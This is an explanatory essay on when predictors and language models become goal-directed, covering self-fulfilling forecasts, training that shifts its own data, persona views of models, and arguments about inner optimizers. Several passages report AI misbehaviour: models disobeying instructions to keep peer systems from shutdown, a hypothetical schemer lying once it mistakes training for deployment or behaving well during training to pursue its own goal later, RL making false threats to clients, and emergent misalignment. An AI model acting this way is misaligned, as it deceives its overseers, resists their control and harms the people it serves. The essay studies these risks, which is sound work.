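### Learning from prices the oracle has moved

Suppose the developers do keep training the oracle while traders are listening. The result depends on how they adjust it. Say it currently announces a probability of 0.7 for the shipyard, which makes the true chance 0.66.

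In ordinary training, the developers wait for the result, treat it as given and move the announcement a little toward it. When the announcement is 0.7, the results average 0.66, so the announcement falls. The true chance falls with it, and the two meet at 0.5. The developers could instead try different announcements and keep whichever does better on the same score. An announcement of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.196, compared with 0.226 for 0.7, so under this method the announcement rises until it reaches 1.

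Treutlein and Hudson prove general versions of this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as constant when working out how to improve a model. Under some technical conditions, training that holds the outcome constant can settle only at fixed points. Methods that score whole announcements by their results lead instead to the performatively optimal forecast. Treutlein and Hudson show something similar for prediction markets, where a trader whose bets barely move the price has little to gain by distorting it. If all the traders are this small, the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

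Ordinary training can still take a price to an extreme. If the oracle announces 0.60 for the bakery, the true chance is 0.65. If its developers retrain it to announce 0.65, the true chance rises to 0.72, and further rounds of retraining raise it to 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and almost 1. If the oracle had started at 0.40, the same process would have taken it to 0. This happens because the bakery's fixed point at 0.5 is unstable, and no step in the process compares the penalties of different announcements.

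The bank run shows the difference between the two kinds of learning more clearly. If the newspaper's AI starts at 0.5 and its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results, it settles at 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. A search through all possible announcements for the one with the lowest penalty leads instead to announcing that a run is certain.

### Learners that change their own data

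Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether apparently harmless training methods can teach a program to change the data it will face later. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the program's score. A training method reveals that incentive if the program tends to learn the behaviour, and otherwise the incentive stays hidden. They built two very simple tests in which an incentive is present but the program ought to ignore it.

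In one test, the program predicts two numbers drawn at random from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will have no spread in the next round and will be easy to predict. Predicting that high adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperating would mean it had learned to give up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

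Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a program in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often failed the tests. They still maximised the same score, but the copying step favoured programs whose earlier moves had left them in a good position. Shorter intervals between copying steps also led to more failures.

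The failure can also occur without copying. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, even though the researchers set it to ignore future rewards completely. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the method would correctly favor defecting. But a program that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, so it rates cooperation at least as highly as defection. It treats a correlation with its own habits as an effect of its current move. Some of these failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, they occurred only with a particular starting point, which included one artificial memory of defecting. Without it, the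 program always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run several copies of the environment and move each program to a different copy at every step, so the benefit of an investment goes to whichever program arrives next. This reduced failures in both tests to near the level of ordinary training, and all the Q-learning runs passed. The main exception was population-based training with only ten programs and a copying step after every round, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

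Context swapping did not work as a remedy in a more realistic simulation, in which a program recommended news articles to ten types of user. Reading about a topic made users more interested in it, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. The program could therefore become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by changing who the users were and what they liked. Population-based training made the program accurate sooner and also changed the users faster, but only among the more accurate programs. Among those less than 60% accurate, programs with population-based training changed their users less than the others did. Context swapping made no clear difference to these effects, perhaps because the copies of the environment drifted apart, so that what worked in one no longer worked in the next.

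The simulated users would have changed under any recommender, because the researchers built those reactions into the environment. Population-based training added a tendency to favour programs that benefited from the changes. The equivalent for a stock oracle would be to train several versions, let each one publish its forecasts, and keep the versions with the best records.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

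Another approach is to score the oracle only on forecasts that could not have affected the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design that does this, called the counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, people read the forecast, but the oracle gets no reward for it. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

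Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast became public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 if the forecast had stayed hidden therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not, because it was not trained to predict those profits. The fixed point for the same company, meaning the forecast that would come true if made public, is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle won't raise the profit to that level, but anyone who relies on its forecast of 6 will be wrong by 1.8.

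Sometimes an error like this is welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants forecasts that turn out false because people acted on them. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so its operators never have to throw away a real answer.

The original design has limits that matter for a stock oracle. Hidden answers are rare, so training is slow. The automatic system can score only what happens when the answer is hidden, so an oracle will not learn to predict whether a medical treatment works unless someone also tests the treatment on those occasions. And when the answer is hidden, people must not ask another oracle the same question.

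That last condition is hard to meet in a competitive market. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing the other one. Suppose that traders react to a single visible forecast as they did in the earlier examples. If one oracle forecasts *r* for the shipyard, the other should forecast 0.1 + 0.8*r*, so each forecast is right, given the other, only when both are 0.5. For the bakery, a pair of forecasts that starts at 0.60 climbs to 1 in the same steps as the retrained oracle's forecasts.

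The fixed points return even though both oracles follow their instructions. A single oracle can also produce them if its operators respond to a hidden answer by rewording the question and asking again. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding fixed points entirely would require forecasts about a world without oracles, and they do not know how to train for that. Still, a pair of oracles that reaches a fixed point this way does not favor fixed points with low penalties, which is an improvement on the oracle that announces 1 for the shipyard.

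### Forecasters who compete

If a forecast affects the outcome through somebody's decision, the decision-maker can instead ask what would happen under each option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For some patients, the risk of death is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast can be right for them, because any forecast up to 70% leads to a 90% risk and any higher forecast leads to a 20% risk. The predictor gets the lowest penalty by announcing exactly 70%, and the patient then gets no extra care.

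The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose the risk is 20% with extra care and 90% without. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the hospital gives the care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely puts the risk with care above 90%, the hospital withholds it, and the accurate forecast of 90% without care has an expected penalty of only 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike.

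Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one by how much it outperforms the others. Suppose a fund manager has to choose between two projects, one with a 0.5 chance of success and the other with a 0.25 chance. Under the logarithmic penalty, a single honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.69, because the manager picks the better project. If the forecaster falsely gives that project a 0.2 chance, the manager picks the other one, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56. With two forecasters, steering the manager to a project that is easier to predict gives neither an advantage, because both are scored on the same project. If one forecaster gives the better project a 0.2 chance, the other honestly gives it 0.5, and the manager goes by the more favourable forecast for each project, the manager still picks the better project. The dishonest forecaster's expected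 penalty is then 0.22 higher than the honest one's.

Hudson proves that under this scheme, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker picks the best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. An equilibrium here is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that their forecasts are combined in a suitable way. Averaging, for instance, is guaranteed to work only with two forecasters. Hudson also proves that no other kind of scoring rule that treats outcomes alike can achieve this result, and concludes that the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

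Hudson also ran experiments with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, using a training method that deliberately let models learn from their influence on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all the actions improved early on but then dropped sharply, and the decisions stopped getting better. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decisions improved. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also reduced manipulation that the model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the opportunity to manipulate.

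This was a toy environment. The method suits a hospital better than a stock market because the hospital can list its options, and the forecast affects the outcome only through the hospital's choice. A public price forecast works through thousands of traders, so the question would have to specify how all of them react. Any detail it leaves out gives the forecasters something to influence. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants without saying what they would order, so a forecast could nudge them toward a particular dish.

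### Having influence and being selected for it

Every trusted stock oracle has influence, because traders react to what it announces. Selection for influence occurs when an oracle announces something, or its developers keep a version of it, because of what the announcement brings about. Only selection for influence counts towards agency in the rough sense of choosing outputs for their effects. A broken station clock can make people miss their train, but we wouldn't call it an agent, because the time it shows wasn't chosen for that effect.

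The oracle's forecasts affect the price, so it lacks the guarantee that made the weather model an easy case. Checking whether its forecasts depend on how traders react is not enough to tell whether it is an agent, because even an honest oracle has to account for their reaction to be right.

A better test is to change how strongly the announcement influences the price without changing which forecast is true. Suppose the shipyard's traders become more sceptical, so *q* = 0.4 + 0.2*r* instead of 0.1 + 0.8*r*. The only fixed point is still 0.5. An oracle that looks for a true forecast will announce 0.5 in both markets. One that minimises its expected penalty will announce 0 or 1 in the original market but 0.5 in the sceptical one, where the expected penalty for announcing an extreme rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Its announcement depends on how much it can reduce its penalty by moving the price, which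 is the kind of sensitivity the forecaster with the radar had.

By this standard, the retrained bakery oracle that drifts to an announcement of 1 is not an agent, or at least its drift is no evidence that it is. The distinction doesn't help traders who lose money when the price moves, but it does affect what the developers should expect next. The drifting oracle will not look for other ways to make prices predictable, whereas an oracle that searches for low penalties may use any it finds. LawZero's consequence-invariance concerns what training rewards, so it restricts how training selects a predictor, not whether the predictor's forecasts influence the outcome.

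Selection can also come from outside the developers' training. Hudson lists economic competition, along with population-based training, among the pressures that could produce manipulative predictors. Suppose several companies sell forecasts of the shipyard's share price, traders react to the market leader's forecasts, and clients switch suppliers when the leader's record is poor. A leader that honestly announces 0.5 will average a penalty of 0.25, while one that always announces 1, perhaps because of a programming error, will average 0.10. Clients will therefore keep the oracle whose false forecasts move the price, even though neither oracle chooses its forecasts for their effects.

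## A language model trained to predict text

A language model forecasts text, and a program can make the forecast come true just by writing the predicted words, whereas a stock oracle's forecast moves the price only if traders believe it.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in human-written documents from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and developers adjust the model to reduce the logarithmic penalty, as they would for a rain forecaster. The resulting base model is like an enormous table with a row for every possible beginning of a document and a column for every token.

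Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs a way to multiply to continue a worked solution to "What is 347 × 28?" They also had a base model complete a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the finished story, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to represent what both characters want, but it doesn't have to want either of them to get the job.

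So far this resembles a weather model with human subject matter. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly notes that a weather emulator can model the world without containing a planner. But predictions of text can influence what people write later, whereas forecasts don't change the rain. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* imagines a model that finds an excellent way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. Developers then train the next model on those, which reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Pretraining could therefore favour computations whose outputs spread, even though the developers scored only predictions. Training only on text from before the first chatbots would prevent this, for the same reason that using old weather records does.

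### From a probability to an email

Suppose an office program gives a base model a text describing an overdue invoice and a reminder in the drafts folder. The text ends just before the clerk's next command. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "send the email", 0.07 to "save the draft" and 0.03 to "delete the draft". If the text comes from an old office log, the model is predicting what the clerk did, and someone can score the prediction by checking the log.

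Now suppose there is no clerk. The program picks one of the three commands at random, using the model's probabilities (researchers call this sampling), and carries it out. On average, 90 of every 100 offices that run this program will email their client. Without any change to the model, the program could instead always choose the most likely command, and all 100 would send the email, or it could print the table for an accountant, and none would.

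Sampling also makes it impossible to judge the forecast by its accuracy, because the program sends the email with whatever probability *r* the model gives to "send the email". In the notation of the stock oracle, *q* = *r* for every announcement, so every announcement is a fixed point. A model that gave 0.90 to "delete the draft" would be just as accurate. The office runs sensibly only because the model learned its probabilities from clerks who were trying to get invoices paid.

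Whether the combination sends the email for the sake of its effects depends on which clerk the text describes. Suppose the text adds that a fault makes the "send" command delete the client's account. A good predictor of competent clerks will now give "send the email" a low probability, so the program's behaviour changes with the effects of its actions, like that of the mouse that could read a sign about the ice. But if the text also mentions that this clerk never reads fault notices, the probability should return to about 0.90, and the program will probably delete the account. Anyone who can edit the text can therefore remove the care about consequences with one sentence.

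### Playing a character

Several writers developed this observation into a general view of language models. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) summarises two early versions. Andreas (2022) argued that models trained on human text learn to model the agents who produced it, and that a prompt picks out one of those agents. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described a model in conversation as role-playing an agent that the prompt specifies, and attributed much of its apparent goal-directedness to the role. The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) called such models simulators, which can simulate things with or without goals. The blog post *Janus Simulators* applies the idea to ChatGPT, which it describes as simulating a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant.

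Marks and colleagues gave the view its current form. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. Further training, called post-training, refines one of them, the Assistant, and users interact mainly with this character. They think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, just as it does to talk about David's.

They are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulation engine and all the goals belong to its characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Between these two views, the model could have a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters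 until the user responded, and so pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

Researchers have since looked for the Assistant inside models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's internal activity for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant close to the consultants' end. For Gemma 2, the only model whose base version they could also analyse, the main directions were nearly identical before and after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that base models encode emotion as well as post-trained ones do.

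These results suggest that post-training selects a character the model could already imitate, but the selection isn't very firm. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations moved a model away from the Assistant character, as did conversations that pressed it to reflect on its own workings. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with a neutral engine. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which prefers the first task, continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, including ones that swapped heads and tails,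 it favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%.

A forecaster who didn't care about the outcome of a coin flip would give each side 50%. The missing word was also part of the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected a prediction about someone else. But this doesn't mean that a hidden agent is behind every prediction. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would.

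### Whether behaving like an agent is enough

If the office program deletes a client's account, the client has lost it whether the model was a clerk or only simulated one. This is a reason to judge agency by behaviour. Levine accepts that the goals of a calculator or compiler belong to its human operator, but thinks AI agents are different. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a person.

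Some tests of intention work the same way. Lassiter and Bent describe a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), who drew on American case law and philosophy to define intentionality as a profile of behaviour. On the protocol's scale for purpose, a system gets 0 if its behaviour is purely reactive, 1 if it can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, 2 if it keeps the goal within a single context, and 3 if it keeps the goal despite distractions. Because the protocol defines intentionality by behaviour, an actor who never broke character would score as well as the person they were playing.

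The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Supporters of the simulator view already say that the Assistant has goals, and a behavioural test scores the model, the prompt and the sampling program together. They still disagree about what should happen when the prompt changes. If the model itself is the agent, its goals should stay the same, but if it is a simulator, a new prompt can bring in an agent with different goals. The evidence is mixed, since the coin flips suggest that goals persist and the drifting personas suggest that they change.

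Language models also imitate people less reliably than either side sometimes assumes. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models and people made different choices when they could choose their own goals. Even Centaur, a model trained to emulate people in experiments, matched them poorly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that the preferences language models report generally do not work as incentives for them, but it did not test the latest frontier models because they were too expensive.

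### What models lose when they learn to act

Training a language model to act can make it worse at predicting text, which suggests that acting well is not just a matter of predicting an agent well. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of reply that people rate highly. They measured how well each version predicted the next token in nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, recent news and chat records. The RLHF versions did consistently worse, even on chat records like those used to train them, and still did worse after the researchers retrained both versions on the collections being tested.

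Overconfidence alone does not explain the RLHF models' worse predictions, because their ranking of words also got worse. Li and colleagues tested this by ignoring the probabilities and counting how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one at the end of a story. After RLHF, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the smaller Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the larger one.

The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. Their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's replies to a prompt. Whole phrases recurred in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

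Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size cannot avoid some trade-off of this kind. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to be able to rely on what it will write later, but to predict other people's documents well, it has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. The greenhouse program could make the temperature predictable by shutting the vent. Similarly, a model can make text predictable if it writes the text itself, but not if somebody else has already written it.

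The argument seems plausible, though the experiments covered few models and only one way of turning a predictor into an agent. It also allows for a larger system that both predicts and acts, using a separate predictor when needed. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) extends the finding to predicting people's behaviour. Post-training made models worse at this across several model families, sizes and training objectives. Newer base models predicted behaviour better than older ones, but post-training worsened their predictions by more.

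### How fully a model pursues its goal

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure only the second. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

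In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, so a tower of two random blocks would average 15 cm. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. To measure its ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured every block that well. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the real ones 16.5 cm, they would beat the random average by 2 cm and 1.5 cm respectively, and the model's score would be 1.5/2 = 0.75.

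Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall a little short in tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below what it could have built.

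The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. But it measures only how a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may also have trained the models to be brief, and a model that skimps on measurements could be pursuing brevity very well. A simulator of people might skimp too, since people often do when a chore is part of a bigger job. The score therefore can't distinguish a half-hearted agent from a good imitation of one.

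In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes one step at a time. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, its imitation of that text interfered with its pursuit of the goal in its prompt.

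They also trained a small program to reconstruct the model's apparent map of the walls and the goal from its internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best ones on this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the map, so many of the failures may have come from false beliefs rather than a lack of purpose. This evidence is suggestive but not strong. With only four possible moves, some wrong ones would match the map by chance, and the real maze accounted for the moves slightly better than the reconstructed map. Simple attempts to edit the internal activity also failed to change the model's behaviour reliably.

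### Rewarding words for what they do

Pretraining scores a token by whether a person wrote it. Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes by what comes of it. Suppose developers continue to train the office model and give it a reward of 1 whenever the client pays. Three actions are possible, and the training includes a common extra penalty for moving away from the base model. The best new probability of each action is then proportional to

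(old probability) × exp(chance of payment / 0.1),

where a number larger than 0.1 would keep the model closer to its starting point.

| Action | Probability after pretraining | Chance that the client pays | Probability after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Phone the client | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Falsely threaten to sue | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

Few clerks make false threats, so the pretrained model rarely does. After reinforcement learning, it makes them most of the time, because they work. If clients had paid after only 10% of threats, the same training would have made the probability of a threat about 0.001. Reinforcement learning therefore passes the causal test for agency, but pretraining does not, because the same old records would give a probability of 0.01 either way.

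Training with reward can only make a text more likely if its probability is above zero after pretraining. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes this training as redistributing probability within what the base model already produces, and finds that the base model strongly affects the outcome. The restriction is weak in practice, because a very large model gives almost any text some small probability.

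Bengio's September post distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning, which reward different effects. Reasoning training rewards a model's private notes for leading to the right answer, so the rewarded effects are on the model's own later words. Agentic training rewards the model for completing tasks with software or people, which are effects on the world. Alignment training rewards answers that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of, so it can reward flattering the rater.

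### Imitation or reward

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio traced the unintended goals of language models to both stages of training. He thinks they inherit a drive for self-preservation from the people they imitate, and that reinforcement learning adds instrumental goals. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation when companies were working so hard to train agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied with the example of peer-preservation, in which models disobey their instructions in order to keep other AI systems from being shut down. It is not clear how this would help the model, whereas people often protect others like themselves.

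This example does not separate the two sources very well. In his September post, Bengio writes that reward-seeking agents with overlapping goals would rationally collaborate, so a model might protect another because it is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for unauthorised shortcuts in realistic tasks, classes the peer-preservation experiments as stress tests that present the other system as a peer. It also notes that models can behave differently when they realise they are being tested.

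A more informative test is to change what a model imitates and see whether its goals change. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining text. The finished assistants behaved worse, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made them behave better. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, when they trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The models began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code does not have this effect when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code. This makes sense if the model is learning what kind of character would write such a reply, since a helpful character would write insecure code only on request.

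A model can also copy a goal from its training text. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The model then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer, so the experiment is better evidence of where the idea came from than of what the model would do.

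Reward is also sufficient without imitation. In 2017, Silver and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train networks from random initial parameters, without human games, to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. The evidence from language models is less clear. Claude's preference between coin flips was absent from its base model, so post-training must have produced it, but post-training can include examples to imitate as well as rewards.

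In many cases the two sources probably work together, as they did in the office. Training on the clerks' records gave the false threat a probability of 0.01, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.72. Without reinforcement learning, the model would still threaten one client in a hundred, because some clerks did. LawZero therefore also marks most of the human text its predictor learns from as things people said instead of facts.

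## A predictor that must plan in order to predict

A predictor might acquire a goal that nobody put in its training text or rewarded it for pursuing, because having the goal makes its answers more accurate. This worry is mostly about hard questions. Suppose someone asks how likely the world chess champion is to play each legal move in a position that has never occurred before. The predictor can't find the answer in old games. But the champion will probably find the strongest move, so the predictor could look for it too, by working through possible moves and replies.

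With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences over six turns. The predictor has to decide which are worth examining. It is then searching for a winning plan and choosing its own calculations, both of which look like an agent's work. Forecasting how a rival firm will respond to a price cut could also require both.

### Does predicting a planner take planning?

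In an older online debate on this question, one side argued that a predictor would not have enough compute to simulate a person's brain in physical detail, so it would probably infer what the person wants and then use its own planning ability to work out how to get it. The other side replied that a rough model of a person predicts most of what they do, and that a network can learn to predict planners without anyone building planning into it. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, plays Go well by recognizing patterns, without looking ahead.

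The strongest argument that a predictor must plan comes from predicting a person who thinks for a long time. Someone working on a hard mathematical problem keeps deciding which idea to try next. A predictor may be able to use familiar patterns to predict what they will say after a minute, but to predict the result of two weeks' work, it would have to choose its own lines of calculation about as well as the mathematician does. Both sides eventually agreed that training could produce this ability without anyone understanding how it works.

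Being able to plan does not by itself give a predictor a goal, but it can make its mistakes more dangerous. A predictor could be excellent at planning but mediocre at working out what people want. If a firm asks what its head of strategy would recommend after a year's thought, and the predictor wrongly infers that this person wants to ruin a competitor by any means, it will return a competent plan for doing so.

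### From accuracy to a goal

The argument that accuracy leads to goals starts with a predictor that literally maximises its accuracy. If it must predict what a camera will record, it does best by seizing the camera and showing it a blank image forever. Developers can avoid rewarding this by training the predictor only on old records, as with the weather model.

Proponents of the argument don't think this is enough. Long before a predictor can interfere with anything, it makes thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run first and when to stop and answer. Training shapes all these decisions to make its predictions more accurate. A very capable predictor will also understand that it runs on a computer and that people act on its answers. If it then discovers a way to get more computing power, doing so would be a natural extension of what it already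 does. Proponents expect this by default, but they don't claim it is logically necessary.

The main objection is that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, whereas the argument assumes a confined agent that is told to predict. Fitting changes the model in small steps, so a scheming predictor would probably have to pass through a stage at which it sometimes mistook a training question for a real one. Suppose it makes this mistake once in 1,000 questions, and then reports a 0.60 chance of rain instead of 0.05 to get something it wants. The lie raises the expected penalty by about 0.7 on that question, or 0.0007 per question on average. Nothing offsets this tiny increase, so training pushes against the scheming.

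Proponents answer that a weak schemer could only predict honestly, and that by the time it learned to do anything else, it could tell training from real use, so its penalty would always match an honest predictor's. Critics point out that a predictor that crashes as soon as training ends would fit the records equally well, yet nobody expects training to produce one. Proponents therefore need a reason to expect goal-seeking in particular. They suggest that a general pursuit of accuracy may be easier to learn than one that excludes every improper method.

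### A search routine, a confined aim and an outward aim

Hubinger and colleagues analyzed this possibility in an influential 2019 paper. They call an inner optimizer a mesa-optimizer. It is a search process with its own aim that arises inside a trained model without anyone designing it. People often confuse the several things that might fit this description. The table separates them by what each would do if the chess predictor found a way to bribe the champion.

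| What the predictor contains | What it does with the chess question | What it does about the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| A search routine | Finds the best move for whichever side it receives as input | Nothing, because a bribe is not a legal chess move |
| An aim confined to the present question | Chooses the calculations that will make this answer most accurate | Considers whether someone else might offer one |
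| An aim in the outside world | Does whatever will make the answer come true | Arranges it, so that the champion plays the predicted move |

The search routine's goal comes from outside it and changes with every call, so the routine is not an inner optimizer in the full sense. To reach the bottom row, a predictor must first start choosing calculations for the sake of accuracy. It must then start treating events outside the computer as further means to accuracy, or start wanting something else entirely, and keep that tendency through training.

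In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that a system trained to imitate people would cause human extinction. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which will discover that controlling people helps it achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns only a plan. For example, if the routine is used to plan how someone with an email account and a bank account could get computers manufactured, it returns a list of keystrokes, and no computers are made unless something types those keystrokes.

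Yudkowsky argued earlier that a predictor has a goal if it directs its attention so as to be accurate, and that control over humanity would help with most goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part directing attention needs beliefs about what its choices do. In all its experience, those choices have affected only a calculation that ended once it produced an answer. The belief that they change a physical computer on Earth would be more complicated and would explain that experience no better. Cohen and Hutter add that even knowing a lot about Earth would not teach it what its choices do there, because knowing what a computer does is different from knowing what would happen if it did something else.

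This reply seems right for a narrow routine that divides its time between lines of play in chess. It is less convincing for a model that was trained on text about computers and can predict what a program would do if someone changed it, since that model would only have to apply the same reasoning to itself. The reply also assumes that the calculations have no visible effects outside the machine before the answer comes out, which stops being true if developers let the predictor search the web or start other programs while it works.

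Hubinger and colleagues suggested that an agent with an outward aim, if one does arise, might behave well during training to keep its parameters from changing, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter object that such a model must also contain a part that imitates people accurately. During training, the agent's only useful job would be to let that part's answers through, which requires no agency. They therefore expect training to replace the agent with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues drew their examples from reinforcement learning and claimed only that an agent could behave this way.

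Their simplest argument is that no human has ever taken control of humanity, so a system that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. This argument does not apply to a predictor of share prices, which does not imitate humans. LawZero, which wants a system that predicts facts rather than one that imitates people, argues instead that dangerous predictors are rare.

### Planning inside trained models

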